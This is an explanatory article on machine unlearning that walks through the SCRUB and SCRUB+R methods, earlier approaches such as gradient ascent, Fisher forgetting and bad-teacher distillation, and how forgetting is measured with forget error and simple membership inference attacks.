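# SCRUB and SCRUB+R: forgetting training data in neural networks and deciding when to stop

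## The task: removing some training examples from a trained network

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a model already trained on them. SCRUB, which Kurmanji, Triantafillou and colleagues introduced in *Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning* (2023), does this for neural networks. It pushes a network's predictions on the chosen examples away from the original ones while keeping its other predictions the same. A variant, SCRUB+R, limits how far the predictions on the chosen examples move.

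Deleting a photograph from a company's disk does not change a network that has already trained on it. Training on the photograph made small adjustments to the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and nobody can simply look up which adjustments came from which photograph. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from France's data protection authority, CNIL, describes each item's contribution as diffuse and the methods for tracing it as still being researched. Ideally, a network that has forgotten an example behaves as though it had never trained on that example.

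Much of the demand for removing training examples comes from privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the "right to be forgotten", lets a person in certain cases require an organisation to erase personal data about them. CNIL holds that this right applies to the trained model as well as the dataset, unless the model is anonymous. How much the organisation must do is in dispute. CNIL regards retraining as the most effective remedy but accepts that its cost may justify refusal. The operator of a large language model may in principle refuse a public figure's request to be removed from it, while an insurer whose model reveals how a customer's claim was settled must in principle offer some solution. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this view with Juliussen and colleagues' argument that Article 17 does entitle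 a person to full retraining.

A reliable way to remove training data with little computation would make that dispute much less heated. In *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping* (2026), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which issues guidance on the GDPR, wrote that developers cannot yet easily delete personal data from a trained model. It added that unlearning may become an alternative to retraining or output filters if algorithms become able to guarantee deletion.

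Developers may also want to remove training examples for reasons other than privacy. They may discover that annotators gave several thousand images the wrong label, or that the labels carry an unwanted association. For example, if annotators tagged women in white coats as nurses and men in white coats as doctors, a network that fits those labels will reproduce the pattern. In these cases, the developer wants the network to stop giving the bad answers and does not need to hide that the examples were ever in the training data.

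### Sets, models and errors

The forget set, $D_f$, contains the training examples whose influence the developer wants to remove. The retain set, $D_r$, contains the training examples the model may keep using. Kurmanji and colleagues consider the standard case, in which these two sets do not overlap and together make up the whole training set. The test set, $D_t$, contains examples not used in training.

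Two networks serve as reference points. The original model is the network trained on all the data, before any forgetting. The retrained model has the same architecture but is trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

For any set $D$ of examples $x$ with labels $y$, a model's error is the share of wrong predictions:

$$\mathrm{Err}(D) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of examples in } D \text{ whose predicted label equals } y}{|D|}$$

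The forget error, retain error and test error are the percentages of examples the model mislabels in the forget, retain and test sets. A model that labels 71 of 100 forget-set images correctly has a forget error of 29%. The original model's forget error is usually at or near 0%, because the model has fitted its training data almost perfectly.

"Correct" always means agreement with the label in the dataset. If that label is wrong, a sensible prediction counts as an error.

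### Probabilities, losses and distances

An image classifier produces one raw score for each class. For a photograph of a dog, the scores might be 2 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for horse. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The probabilities here are 0.67 for dog, 0.24 for cat and 0.09 for horse.

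Cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labelled class. The loss here is 0.41 with the label "dog" and would be 2.41 with the label "horse". The loss approaches zero as that probability approaches one, and has no upper limit.

Gradient descent trains the network by moving every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Gradient ascent takes the same step in the opposite direction. For example, if the loss is $w^2$ and the weight is $w = 1$, the slope is 2. With a learning rate of 0.1, descent moves the weight by $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$, which lowers it to 0.8 and the loss from 1 to 0.64. Ascent raises the weight to 1.2 and the loss to 1.44.

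KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one set of probabilities $q$ lies from another set $p$:

$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log\frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The divergence between two networks is 0 if they give the dog photograph identical probabilities, and 0.42 if the second network swaps the values for dog and cat. The formula doesn't use labels, so the divergence is suitable for comparing a network with an earlier copy of itself, as SCRUB does.

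Two models with the same forget error can differ a good deal in how confidently they classify the forgotten examples, and so in their loss. If one model gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 and another gives it 0.99, both predictions count as correct, but the losses are 0.67 and 0.01.

### Retraining as the standard

Retraining without the forget set guarantees that it has no influence on the new model's weights. Researchers call this exact unlearning. Methods that adjust the original model are approximate, and most of them, including SCRUB, come without a proof that the forget set's influence is gone.

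In *Are we making progress in unlearning?*, Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) describe a typical case from a competition they organised. A network learns to estimate age from photographs of faces, and some of the people in the photographs then ask for their data to be deleted. Retraining after every request would take too much computation, so the organisers looked for algorithms whose results come close to those of retraining. They compared distributions of networks, because retraining twice with different random starting weights, or a different order of examples, gives slightly different networks.

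Researchers disagree about how far to rely on the retrained model as a standard. *Erase at the Core* (2026) treats it as the "gold-standard reference". *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026), which deals with models of images and text, rejects that status because the retain set may contain information correlated with the forget set, and because another training recipe would have produced a different, equally valid model. Kurmanji and colleagues recount two older objections. Thudi and colleagues proved that training on two datasets with no examples in common can produce arbitrarily similar weights, so matching the retrained model's weights does not prove that a model has forgotten anything. Goel and colleagues pointed out that changing the training settings can change the retrained model, so a model may differ from one particular retrained model and still have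 forgotten the data.

These objections apply most strongly to comparing weights. The retrained model's average forget error seems fairly stable across runs. When Kurmanji and colleagues removed 100 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour pictures in ten classes, retraining gave a forget error of 29.3% with the ResNet architecture and 26.7% with All-CNN. The standard deviation over three runs was about 2.5 points for ResNet and 3 for All-CNN. These averages don't show how consistent the results are for individual images.

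### The simplest membership inference attack

A membership inference attack uses a model's outputs to infer whether an example was in its training data. The simplest form uses only the model's loss on each example. Networks tend to have lower losses on the examples they trained on, so the attacker chooses a threshold and classifies every example with a loss below it as a member of the training data.

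Take 100 images from the forget set and 100 unseen images. Suppose 90 of the first group and 40 of the second fall below the threshold. The attacker is right about 90 members and 60 non-members, or 150 out of 200, which is 75%. In general, if $a$ is the share of forget-set images below the threshold and $b$ the share of unseen ones, then on a balanced set

$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\bigl(a + (1 - b)\bigr)$$

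When the losses of the two groups have the same distribution, $a$ equals $b$ wherever the attacker puts the threshold, and the accuracy is 50%, the same as random guessing.

The attack also works in reverse. Suppose a method overshoots and raises the losses on the forget set until only 10 of those 100 images stay below the threshold, against 40 of the unseen ones. The attacker's old rule is now right only 35% of the time, but an attacker who flips every answer is right 65% of the time. This is why *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* warns that, once attack success falls below chance, a lower score does not always mean the forget set is harder to distinguish from unseen data.

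Kurmanji and colleagues trained a logistic regression classifier on some of the losses and tested it on the rest. Because its only input is the loss, the classifier amounts to a threshold, and it learns both where to put the threshold and which side to call "forgotten". They took the unseen images from the same class as the forgotten ones, because otherwise the classifier might learn to tell dogs from ships instead of learning whether an image was in the training set.

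On the 100 CIFAR-10 images, with the ResNet architecture, the attack was right 65.3% of the time against the original model and 54.0% against the retrained model. The second figure should be 50%, since the retrained model had trained on neither group. But the accuracy of random guessing on 200 images typically differs from 50% by about 3.5 points, so small differences around 50% mean little. The attack is also weak because it applies the same threshold to easy and hard images, and later researchers turned to attacks with a separate rule for each example.

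### How high the forget error should be

The simplest measure of forgetting is a rise in the forget error, but how high it should go depends on what the developer wants to forget and why. Kurmanji and colleagues distinguish three purposes. For removing biases, they want the highest forget error possible, since the network should never again predict the unwanted labels. For resolving confusion, their name for repairing damage from wrong labels, they also want a high forget error, because each error means the network did not predict the wrong label. For user privacy, they want a forget error only as high as the retrained model's, because a higher one makes the deleted examples stand out, as in the reversed attack above.

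The retrained model's forget error itself varies enormously from one forget set to another. Kurmanji and colleagues measured these values with ResNet:

| Forget set | Forget error of the retrained model |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, every training image of one class | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, 100 images of that class | 29.3% |
| Lacuna-10 (faces of ten celebrities), 100 images of one person | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 images with swapped labels | 98.6% |
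| CIFAR-5 (500 training images in five classes), 100 images with swapped labels | 90.3% |

The first row is a case of class forgetting, which removes every training example of a class. A network whose training data contain no dogs has no reason to answer "dog", so it gets every dog wrong. The second row is selective forgetting, which removes only some examples of a class. Here thousands of other dogs remain in the retain set, and the network learns from them what dogs look like. It then labels about 71 of the 100 removed images correctly without ever having trained on them. (The terms vary: *Erase at the Core* speaks of class-wise and sample-wise forgetting, and *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) of class-wise and random-subset forgetting.)

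A correct answer on a deleted image therefore doesn't prove that the network remembers it. The ordinary test error can't replace the missing target either, because the comparison has to use images of the same kind as the deleted ones. In the selective case, the retrained model's error was 29.3% on the deleted images but 17.4% on the test set of all ten classes, presumably because the deleted images came from a class that is harder than most.

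On the celebrity faces, the original model's forget error is 0% and the target, the retrained model's forget error, is 1.7%. The difference is only one or two images in a hundred, so forget error can barely show whether a model has forgotten anything.

In the rows with swapped labels, the network learns the true classes from the retain set, so it disagrees with nearly all the wrong labels. Its error is below 100% because it sometimes makes the same mistake without having been trained on the wrong label. For wrong labels and for whole classes, "as high as possible" and "as high as the retrained model" are therefore nearly the same target. The two targets differ when the forget set consists of correctly labelled examples and the retain set holds many more like them, which is usually the case when a person asks for deletion.

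### Three competing demands

Resetting a network's weights to random values erases what it learned from the examples, but also everything else it learned. A useful method must remove the examples' influence while keeping the retain error and the test error close to where they were, and it must take clearly less time than retraining. Triantafillou and colleagues enforced the time condition with a hard limit of roughly 20% of the retraining time.

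The demands conflict, as the selective CIFAR-10 experiments of Kurmanji and colleagues show. Continuing to train the original ResNet on the retain set alone was about three times as fast as retraining and left the test error unchanged, but the forget error stayed at 0%. Bad-T, which trains the network to imitate a deliberately incompetent one on the forget set, was about twenty times as fast as retraining and raised the forget error to 34.7%, not far from the retrained model's. But the network then misclassified 14.5% of the retain set, on which the original model had made no mistakes. Fisher forgetting, an earlier method meant to erase information from the weights directly, reached a forget error of only 3% and took roughly fourteen times as long as retraining.

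## Before 2023: raising the error on deleted data, and the danger of raising it too far

### Gradient ascent

The most direct way to raise the forget error is gradient ascent on the forget set, which raises the loss on the deleted examples at every step. This method, called NegGrad (short for "negative gradient"), takes little compute and needs no other data. But nothing limits how high the loss rises, and the same steps also change the network's predictions on the retain set.

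A classifier with only two weights shows both problems. Suppose it takes two measurements of an image, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and computes the score $s = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The probability of "dog" is $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, which is the softmax function for two classes. If the label is "dog", the loss is $-\ln p$, and one step of gradient ascent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the weights to

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,(1-p)\,x$$

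Let the weights be $(1, 0)$, the learning rate 2 and the image to forget $(1, 1)$. Its score is 1, so $p$ is 0.73. Each weight falls by $2 \times 0.27 = 0.54$, and the new weights are $(0.46, -0.54)$. The step has these effects on three images of dogs:

| Image | Measurements | Probability of "dog" before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | (1, 1) | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Retained, A | (0.5, 1) | 0.62 | 0.42 |
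| Retained, B | (1, −1) | 0.73 | 0.73 |

The classifier now gets both the forgotten image and retained image A wrong. The damage to a retained image depends on its overlap with the forgotten one, which is calculated by multiplying their corresponding measurements and adding the results. The overlap is 1.5 for A and 0 for B. In a deep network, gradients replace the measurements, and images that look alike tend to overlap most. *Forgetting Has Neighbors* (2026) calls the resulting harm "localized collateral forgetting" and measures it separately on the affected classes.

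The next step would be almost twice as large, because $1-p$ has grown from 0.27 to 0.52. Steps in gradient ascent grow as the prediction gets worse, whereas steps in ordinary training shrink as the network fits an example. Because cross-entropy has no upper limit, the ascent steps never shrink to zero.

In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2019) tested a version with two safeguards. They trained on the whole dataset, reversing the gradient only for the forget set, and capped the loss at chance level, which is $\ln 10 = 2.30$ for ten classes. When they removed a whole class of CIFAR-10 from an All-CNN network, the forget error rose to 100%, matching the retrained model. When they removed only 100 images of the class, it stayed at 0%, while the retrained model's was 19.3%. Presumably the thousands of retained images of that class kept the predictions correct.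 Even the network that had lost the whole class relearned it quickly, and they took this as a sign that most of the information was still in the weights. Kurmanji and colleagues later tuned a similar combination, NegGrad+, to compare with SCRUB.

### Estimating the right change to the weights

Golatkar and colleagues' own proposal, Fisher forgetting, adds random noise to the weights. The Fisher information of a weight estimates how strongly the network's predictions on the retain set respond to a small change in that weight. Weights with high Fisher information get little noise, while those that matter little to the retain set get a lot, in the hope that this destroys what they stored about the forget set.

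On the 100 CIFAR-10 images, this raised the forget error to 23.3%, close to the target of 19.3%. But it also raised the retain error from 0% to 8% and the test error from 14.4% to 19.8%. The method is also slower than retraining, and it can fail altogether. When *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning* (Goel, Prabhu and colleagues, 2022) used it to remove a whole class from a small dataset, the network still assigned 95% of the deleted images to that class.

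In *Forgetting Outside the Box*, Golatkar, Achille and Soatto (2020) argued that the distance between the original and retrained weights is too large to cover with noise alone without damaging the rest of the network. Their second method first moves the weights towards where retraining would have put them, then adds a smaller amount of noise. To estimate that position without retraining, they treat the network's outputs as a linear function of its weights, which is roughly true when the weights stay close to a pre-trained starting point. For a linear model with a squared-error loss, a formula gives the final weights of training both with and without the forget set, and the method moves the weights by the difference between the two.

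The formula relies on the neural tangent kernel (NTK), a matrix that records the overlap between every pair of examples. The formula also removes from the step any direction that would change the predictions on the retain set. In the two-weight classifier, if A is the only retained image, moving the weights along $(-0.4, 0.2)$ lowers the forgotten image's score and leaves A's score unchanged. If B's score must also stay the same, no such direction remains. Large networks usually have many more weights than training examples, which leaves more directions to choose from.

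The main weakness is the size of the matrix, which grows with the square of the product of the number of retained images and the number of classes. The original experiments used only 500 training images in five classes. For the full CIFAR-10 training set, which has 50,000 images in ten classes, the matrix would have about 250 billion entries and take up roughly a terabyte. The reported results on the small datasets were close to those of retraining. Kurmanji and colleagues repeated the set-up and found that the method forgot poorly. They suspected that the retrained weights often lie further from the original ones than either the Fisher or the NTK method assumes.

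### Retraining only the last layers

Goel and colleagues tried two simpler methods, which freeze the early layers of an image network and change only the last $k$. They freeze the early layers because these detect general features and take most of the computation, while the later layers are more specific to the dataset. EU-k ("exact unlearning") resets the last $k$ layers and trains them from scratch on the retain set. CF-k ("catastrophic forgetting") continues to train them on the retain set from their current values, in the hope that the network will forget the data it is no longer trained on.

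They tested EU-k and CF-k on removing a class from the small dataset, with $k = 10$. After EU-k, the network still assigned 2% of the deleted images to the removed class, but the procedure took 10.8 seconds, only slightly less than the 12.3 seconds for full retraining. CF-k took 5.2 seconds and left 15.6% of the deleted images assigned to that class.

The frozen layers are the weak point because they were trained on the deleted images. When Goel and colleagues swapped the labels of some cats and dogs and then tried to remove the effect, retraining only the last layer left most of the confusion. *Challenging Forgets* (2024) found a similar shortfall with correctly labelled data. After EU-k removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, the forget error was 1.6%, compared with 5.9% for the retrained model.

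### A deliberately bad teacher

In 2022 Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues, in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, replaced "get this wrong" with a definite set of probabilities to imitate. Their method, which Kurmanji and colleagues call Bad-T, uses three networks. The student starts as a copy of the original model. On the retain set it learns to match the original model, the competent teacher. On the forget set it learns to match a network with random, untrained weights, the incompetent teacher. For each example $x$ the loss is

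$$\begin{cases} D_{KL}\bigl(T_{\text{competent}}(x)\,\|\,S(x)\bigr) & \text{if } x \text{ is in the retain set} \\ D_{KL}\bigl(T_{\text{incompetent}}(x)\,\|\,S(x)\bigr) & \text{if } x \text{ is in the forget set} \end{cases}$$

where $S$ is the student and $T$ a teacher. Unlike gradient ascent, this has a natural stopping point, since the loss is zero once the student agrees with the right teacher on every example. The method is fast partly because it uses only a small part of the retain set.

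An untrained network is a poor model of ignorance, though. It cannot recognise anything, whereas a network that has never trained on one particular photograph of a dog can usually still recognise the dog. The difference shows up even where the forget error looks right. Chundawat and colleagues trained a ResNet to sort images into 20 broad categories and then removed all the rockets from the vehicles. The retrained model put 3% of the rockets in the correct category and the bad-teacher model 2%, so their forget errors nearly matched. But a membership inference attack gave the rockets a probability of 0.98 of being training data under the original model, 0.52 under the retrained model and 0.00 under the bad-teacher model. Chundawat and colleagues counted a lower probability as better, but 0.00 would be very informative to an attacker who knows that unseen images score around 0.5.

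This failure may depend on the type of data. *RULER* (2026) adapted the method to tables of records, using the true labels instead of a competent teacher for the retain set. The adapted version passed the tests based on the model's outputs.

### The Streisand effect

The worry that forgetting can make an example conspicuous goes back to the 2019 paper by Golatkar and colleagues. A patent application by Shintre and Dhaliwal had defined removing a person's data by a change in the model's loss. Golatkar and colleagues objected that such a change is not real forgetting and can produce a "Streisand effect", named after Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous.

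Golatkar and colleagues demonstrated this danger with random labels rather than gradient ascent. They gave the images in the forget set random labels, continued training, and examined the entropy of the network's predictions. Entropy is 0 when the network puts all its probability on one class, and $\ln 10 = 2.30$ when it spreads the probability evenly over ten. The original model was confident about the forget set. The retrained model was less confident, and its entropy values varied widely. After training on random labels, the values for the forgotten images clustered tightly around chance level, where hardly any ordinary image lies. They concluded that the procedure could reveal more about the deleted images than the original model did. They based this conclusion on the shape of the histograms and did not attack the network to confirm it. Their 2020 paper did include a membership inference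 attack, and they treated a success rate below the retrained model's as a possible sign of the same effect.

Chundawat and colleagues give a clearer reason to distrust a very high forget error. Suppose a network has to forget its pictures of Boeing aircraft. If it then labels every Boeing as a mushroom or the sea, but recognises other aeroplanes as before, it must still be able to tell a Boeing from other aeroplanes, using information that the developer wanted to remove.

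If too low an error shows that the network remembers and too high an error shows that somebody made it forget, the obvious target is the error of the retrained model. Golatkar and colleagues built this into the quantity they tried to minimise:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[L_{D_r}(S(w))\bigr] + \lambda\, D_{KL}\bigl(P(S(w)\mid D)\;\|\;P(S_0(w)\mid D_r)\bigr)$$

$S(w)$ stands for the weights after forgetting, and $S_0(w)$ for weights from training on the retain set alone, with or without added noise. The divergence compares the distributions of the two over many random training runs. Resetting the network would reduce the divergence to zero, so the first term, the loss on the retain set, is needed to penalise resetting. $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for better forgetting.

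### Objections to the retrained model as a target

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, showed how different data can lead to the same weights. A training step uses the average gradient of a small batch of examples, and different batches can have the same average. For a single weight, gradients of 1 and 3 average to 2, as do gradients of 0 and 4. A developer could therefore reach practically the same weights through training steps that never use the deleted example.

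Thudi and colleagues compare the problem to a castle built from borrowed Lego bricks. One friend wants a brick back, but the builder can return an identical, unused brick borrowed from another friend and leave the castle as it is. It is then unclear whether the first friend's brick has been removed. They conclude that only the procedure can establish forgetting, and that an outsider must be able to check that the developer followed it. This is of little help to a person whose photograph an attacker can still identify as training data, because the harm is the same however the weights were produced.

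Goel and colleagues argued against testing forgetting by comparison with one particular retrained model. They gave the extreme example of a network with random weights, which contains no information about the forget set but fails any test that compares its weights or outputs with the retrained model's. A close match is therefore not necessary for forgetting. It is not enough either, because they proved that two networks can have almost the same weights and test error but differ sharply in fairness, meaning how evenly their accuracy is spread over groups.

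Published results suggest that this problem occurs in practice. When Golatkar and colleagues removed 100 images of one person from the Lacuna-10 faces, their retrained ResNet had a forget error of 29.0%. Kurmanji and colleagues reported 1.7% for nominally the same experiment. The earlier paper used a smaller version of the network, and the training recipes or sampled faces may also have differed. A method with a forget error of 15% would have forgotten too little compared with the first retrained network and far too much compared with the second.

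Such definitions are also hard to check in practice, because comparing a model with the retrained one requires doing the retraining. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) calls definitions of this kind "generally not auditable" and replaces them with a test of statistical independence that needs no retrained model. Chundawat and colleagues had already proposed a score for how closely a model's predictions on the forget set resemble those of an untrained network, where 1 means complete agreement. They suggested using the model's own score on a test set, which it has never learned, as a stand-in for the ideal value. SCRUB+R also takes its target from unseen data.

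Kurmanji and colleagues responded to the objections by using a different measure for each of their three purposes. They used the forget error for biases, the number of mix-ups between the mislabelled classes for confusion, and the success of membership inference attacks for privacy. None of these measures compares weights, and the attacks don't require a particular retrained model as a reference. Goel and colleagues' objection still partly applies to privacy, because the target there is still the retrained model's forget error, which changes with the training recipe. Attacks are also an imperfect test, because a model that withstands one attack may fail against a better one.

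## SCRUB in 2023: a student that departs from its teacher on chosen data

Like the bad-teacher method, SCRUB trains a student network that starts as a copy of the original model, but its only teacher is the original model. The student should agree with the teacher on the retain set and disagree with it on the forget set, though SCRUB doesn't prescribe what it should predict instead. The name stands for "SCalable Remembering and Unlearning unBound". "Unbound" means that SCRUB doesn't rely on assumptions such as that of the Fisher and NTK methods, which assume that the retrained weights lie close to the original ones.

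### Building the objective

Kurmanji and colleagues keep the teacher's weights, $w^o$, fixed and change only the student's weights, $w^u$. They measure the distance between the two networks on an example $x$ by the KL divergence between their predictions:

$$d(x; w^u) = D_{KL}\bigl(p(f(x; w^o))\,\|\,p(f(x; w^u))\bigr)$$

Here $f(x; w)$ stands for the raw scores of a network with weights $w$, and $p$ for the softmax function.

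They built the objective in three stages. The simplest version only moves the student away from the teacher on the $N_f$ examples of the forget set:

$$\min_{w^u}\; -\frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{x_f \in D_f} d(x_f; w^u)$$

Because of the minus sign, minimising this expression maximises the distance. The network got worse on the forget set, as intended, but also on the retain set. Gradient ascent has the same side effect, since both sets depend on the same weights.

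The next version therefore adds the average distance on the $N_r$ examples of the retain set, which the student has to keep small:

$$\min_{w^u}\; \frac{1}{N_r}\sum_{x_r \in D_r} d(x_r; w^u) \;-\; \frac{1}{N_f}\sum_{x_f \in D_f} d(x_f; w^u)$$

Using averages gives a small forget set as much influence as a large retain set. With 100 images to forget and 39,900 to retain, each forgotten image has 399 times the weight of a retained one.

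The final version also includes the ordinary training loss on the retain set, the cross-entropy $l$. Let $\bar d_r$ and $\bar d_f$ be the average distances on the retain set and the forget set, as above, and $\bar l_r$ the average cross-entropy on the retain set. The objective is then

$$\min_{w^u}\; \alpha\,\bar d_r(w^u) + \gamma\,\bar l_r(w^u) - \bar d_f(w^u)$$

On the retain set, the loss has a term for agreement with the teacher, weighted by $\alpha$, and a cross-entropy term for the correct labels, weighted by $\gamma$. The developer chooses both weights. Together, the two terms pull each prediction towards a weighted average of the teacher's probabilities and the label. For example, if the teacher gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 and $\alpha$ equals $\gamma$, the weighted sum of the terms is smallest when the student gives that class 0.95. If the teacher already gives every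 correct label a probability near 1, this average is nearly the same as the teacher's prediction, and the cross-entropy term adds little.

### How hard the loss pushes the student away

The gradient of the KL divergence shows how a max-step, SCRUB's pass over the forget set, changes the student's predictions. Let $p_k$ and $q_k$ be the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to class $k$, and let $z_k$ be the student's raw score for it. The softmax function gives $\log q_k = z_k - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$. Putting this into the formula for the divergence, and using the fact that the teacher's probabilities add up to one, gives

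$$D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k\log p_k \;-\; \sum_k p_k z_k \;+\; \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The first sum doesn't depend on the student. The derivative of the second part with respect to $z_k$ is $-p_k$, and that of the third is $e^{z_k}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is $q_k$. The gradient is therefore

$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z_k} = q_k - p_k$$

*Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (Peng, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for the usual case, in which a student learns to imitate a teacher. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient from the scores, which narrows the gap between the two networks, while SCRUB's max-step adds it and widens the gap.

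Suppose the teacher gives three classes the probabilities (0.90, 0.05, 0.05):

| Student's probabilities | Divergence from the teacher | Gradient for the three scores |
|---|---|---|
| (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.226 | (−0.30, 0.15, 0.15) |
| (0.20, 0.40, 0.40) | 1.146 | (−0.70, 0.35, 0.35) |

In the second row, a max-step lowers the score of the teacher's top class and raises the other two. In the third row, the student is further from the teacher and the push is more than twice as strong. As the student's probability for the first class approaches zero, the push on that score approaches 0.90, while the divergence grows without limit. The forget term therefore has no minimum where the student could settle, so the developer has to decide when to stop.

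The formula also raises the score of the most probable wrong class the most. If the student's probabilities are (0.60, 0.25, 0.15), the gradient is (−0.30, 0.20, 0.10), so the second class gains more than the third and the gap between them widens. If nothing else constrained the scores, the student would end up confident in one wrong answer instead of spreading its probability evenly, as an untrained network roughly does.

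In principle, the student can also depart from the teacher by becoming more certain than it. At (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) the gradient is (0.08, −0.04, −0.04), and a max-step raises the first score further. This push is weak because it can never exceed 0.10, the gap between the teacher's probability and one. If the teacher is nearly certain of the images it trained on, the push is close to zero.

### What sets an identical copy moving

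At the start, the student's predictions equal the teacher's on every example, so the gradient is zero and the loss alone cannot move the student in the first max-step. In practice, several things other than the loss can make the two networks' outputs differ.

Batch normalisation, which both ResNet and the version of All-CNN used here contain, is one reason the student's and teacher's outputs can differ even when their weights are identical. It rescales the values inside the network by their mean and variance, which come from the current batch in training mode and from averages stored during earlier training in evaluation mode. Programs that train a student usually put the student in training mode and the teacher in evaluation mode. The resulting difference may be large for SCRUB, because a forget batch often contains images of only one class, whose mean can be far from the stored averages.

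Weight decay has a similar effect. It shrinks every weight slightly at each update, even when the gradient of the loss is zero. With plain gradient descent, the settings that Kurmanji and colleagues used in their small experiments would shrink the weights by 0.005% per update. In their larger experiments, the shrinkage would be 200 times smaller.

Rounding errors alone can make a student depart from its teacher. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch*, started each student as an exact copy of its teacher and trained it for 300 steps with the KL divergence as the only loss. The student should not have changed, but with the standard functions of PyTorch, a widely used programming library, it moved in all 2,160 runs. How far it moved depended mainly on the optimiser. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which makes each step proportional to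 the gradient, barely changed the predictions. Adam rescales its steps, so even a tiny gradient can produce a full-size step. With Adam, standard 32-bit precision and the highest learning rate, 0.01, the student's top prediction differed from the teacher's on 31% to 47% of inputs. At 0.0003, which is closer to SCRUB's starting rate of 0.0005, it differed on 1% to 2%.

In those runs the loss kept pulling the student back towards the teacher. A max-step would amplify the same small error. Kurmanji and colleagues found that Adam worked better in their small experiments and that either optimiser worked in the larger ones.

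Even if the first max-step changed nothing, the next pass over the retain set would make the student differ from the teacher, because the cross-entropy gradient isn't zero as long as any retained prediction is less than certain. The second max-step would then have a difference to increase.

### Alternating between the two sets

When Kurmanji and colleagues minimised the whole objective at once, the loss oscillated, which they put down to interference between the two goals. They took a remedy from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another, the discriminator, tries to tell them from real ones. Training such a pair is similarly unstable, and developers often train the discriminator for several steps before each update of the other network. SCRUB likewise separates its two goals:

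1. Copy the teacher's weights to the student.
2. Go through the forget set once in small batches, moving the weights in the direction that increases the distance from the teacher (the max-step).
3. Go through the retain set once in small batches, moving the weights in the direction that reduces the distance from the teacher and the cross-entropy, weighted by $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ (the min-step).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.
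5. Finish with further min-steps, to repair any remaining damage to the retain set.

The two-weight classifier from the discussion of gradient ascent shows why alternating max-steps and min-steps can work. Its original weights are (1, 0), the image to forget is (1, 1), and retained image A is (0.5, 1). For simplicity, A is the only retained image and $\gamma$ is zero. Suppose a max-step moves the weights to (0.46, −0.54), as gradient ascent did. A min-step then adjusts them until the student's probability for A matches the teacher's again.

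| Stage | Weights | Probability of "dog", forgotten image | Probability of "dog", image A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | (1, 0) | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| After the max-step | (0.46, −0.54) | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| After the min-step | (0.78, 0.11) | 0.71 | 0.62 |

The min-step repairs A completely but also undoes most of the forgetting, because A and the forgotten image are so similar. A small part of the forgetting remains because moving the weights towards (0.78, 0.11) affects the forgotten image and not A. If every max-step were as large as this one, the forgotten image's score would fall by 0.11 per round, and after ten rounds the classifier would get that image wrong while still giving A the teacher's probability. The forgotten image's probability would rise and fall along the way. If image B had to keep its probability too, the min-steps would undo the forgetting entirely.

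*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (2025) expresses this procedure as a loss that changes between passes. The loss uses the retain terms on even-numbered passes and during the last stretch of training, and the forget term on all other passes. The paper also gives the forget term its own weight, so the strength of the max-step can be adjusted.

The number of updates matters as much as the weights in the formula. Kurmanji and colleagues trained on 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. To forget 100 of them, they used batches of 16 images from the forget set and 64 from the retain set, so each max-step had 7 updates and each min-step had 624. Over five rounds, the student received 35 updates away from the teacher and 3,120 back towards it.

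They chose separate batch sizes to control these numbers. To remove a whole class of 4,000 images from ResNet, they used forget batches of 512, so a max-step had 8 updates, almost the same as for 100 images.

The learning rate starts at 0.0005 and later drops to a tenth of that. "Towards Unbounded Machine Unlearning" describes this reduction as crucial for controlling the oscillation. Training stops when the forget error has risen without harming the retain error, which took between two and ten max-steps in the paper's experiments. SCRUB+R adds a rule for going back to an earlier round when the forget error has risen too far.

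### Leaving out one part at a time

Kurmanji and colleagues tested which parts of SCRUB matter by removing some of them and plotting the errors during training. They did this for ResNet and All-CNN, on CIFAR-5 and on Lacuna-5, a set of 500 training images of five celebrities.

| Change to SCRUB | Effect |
|---|---|
| Only max-steps | The forget error rises, but the retain and validation errors rise too |
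| Too few max-steps | The forget error drops again |
| No final min-steps | Even a longer run never combines a high forget error with low errors elsewhere |
| No cross-entropy term | The network loses a small but consistent protection for its other predictions, and the forget error is sometimes higher |

The validation error is the error on held-out images that the developer uses for choosing settings.

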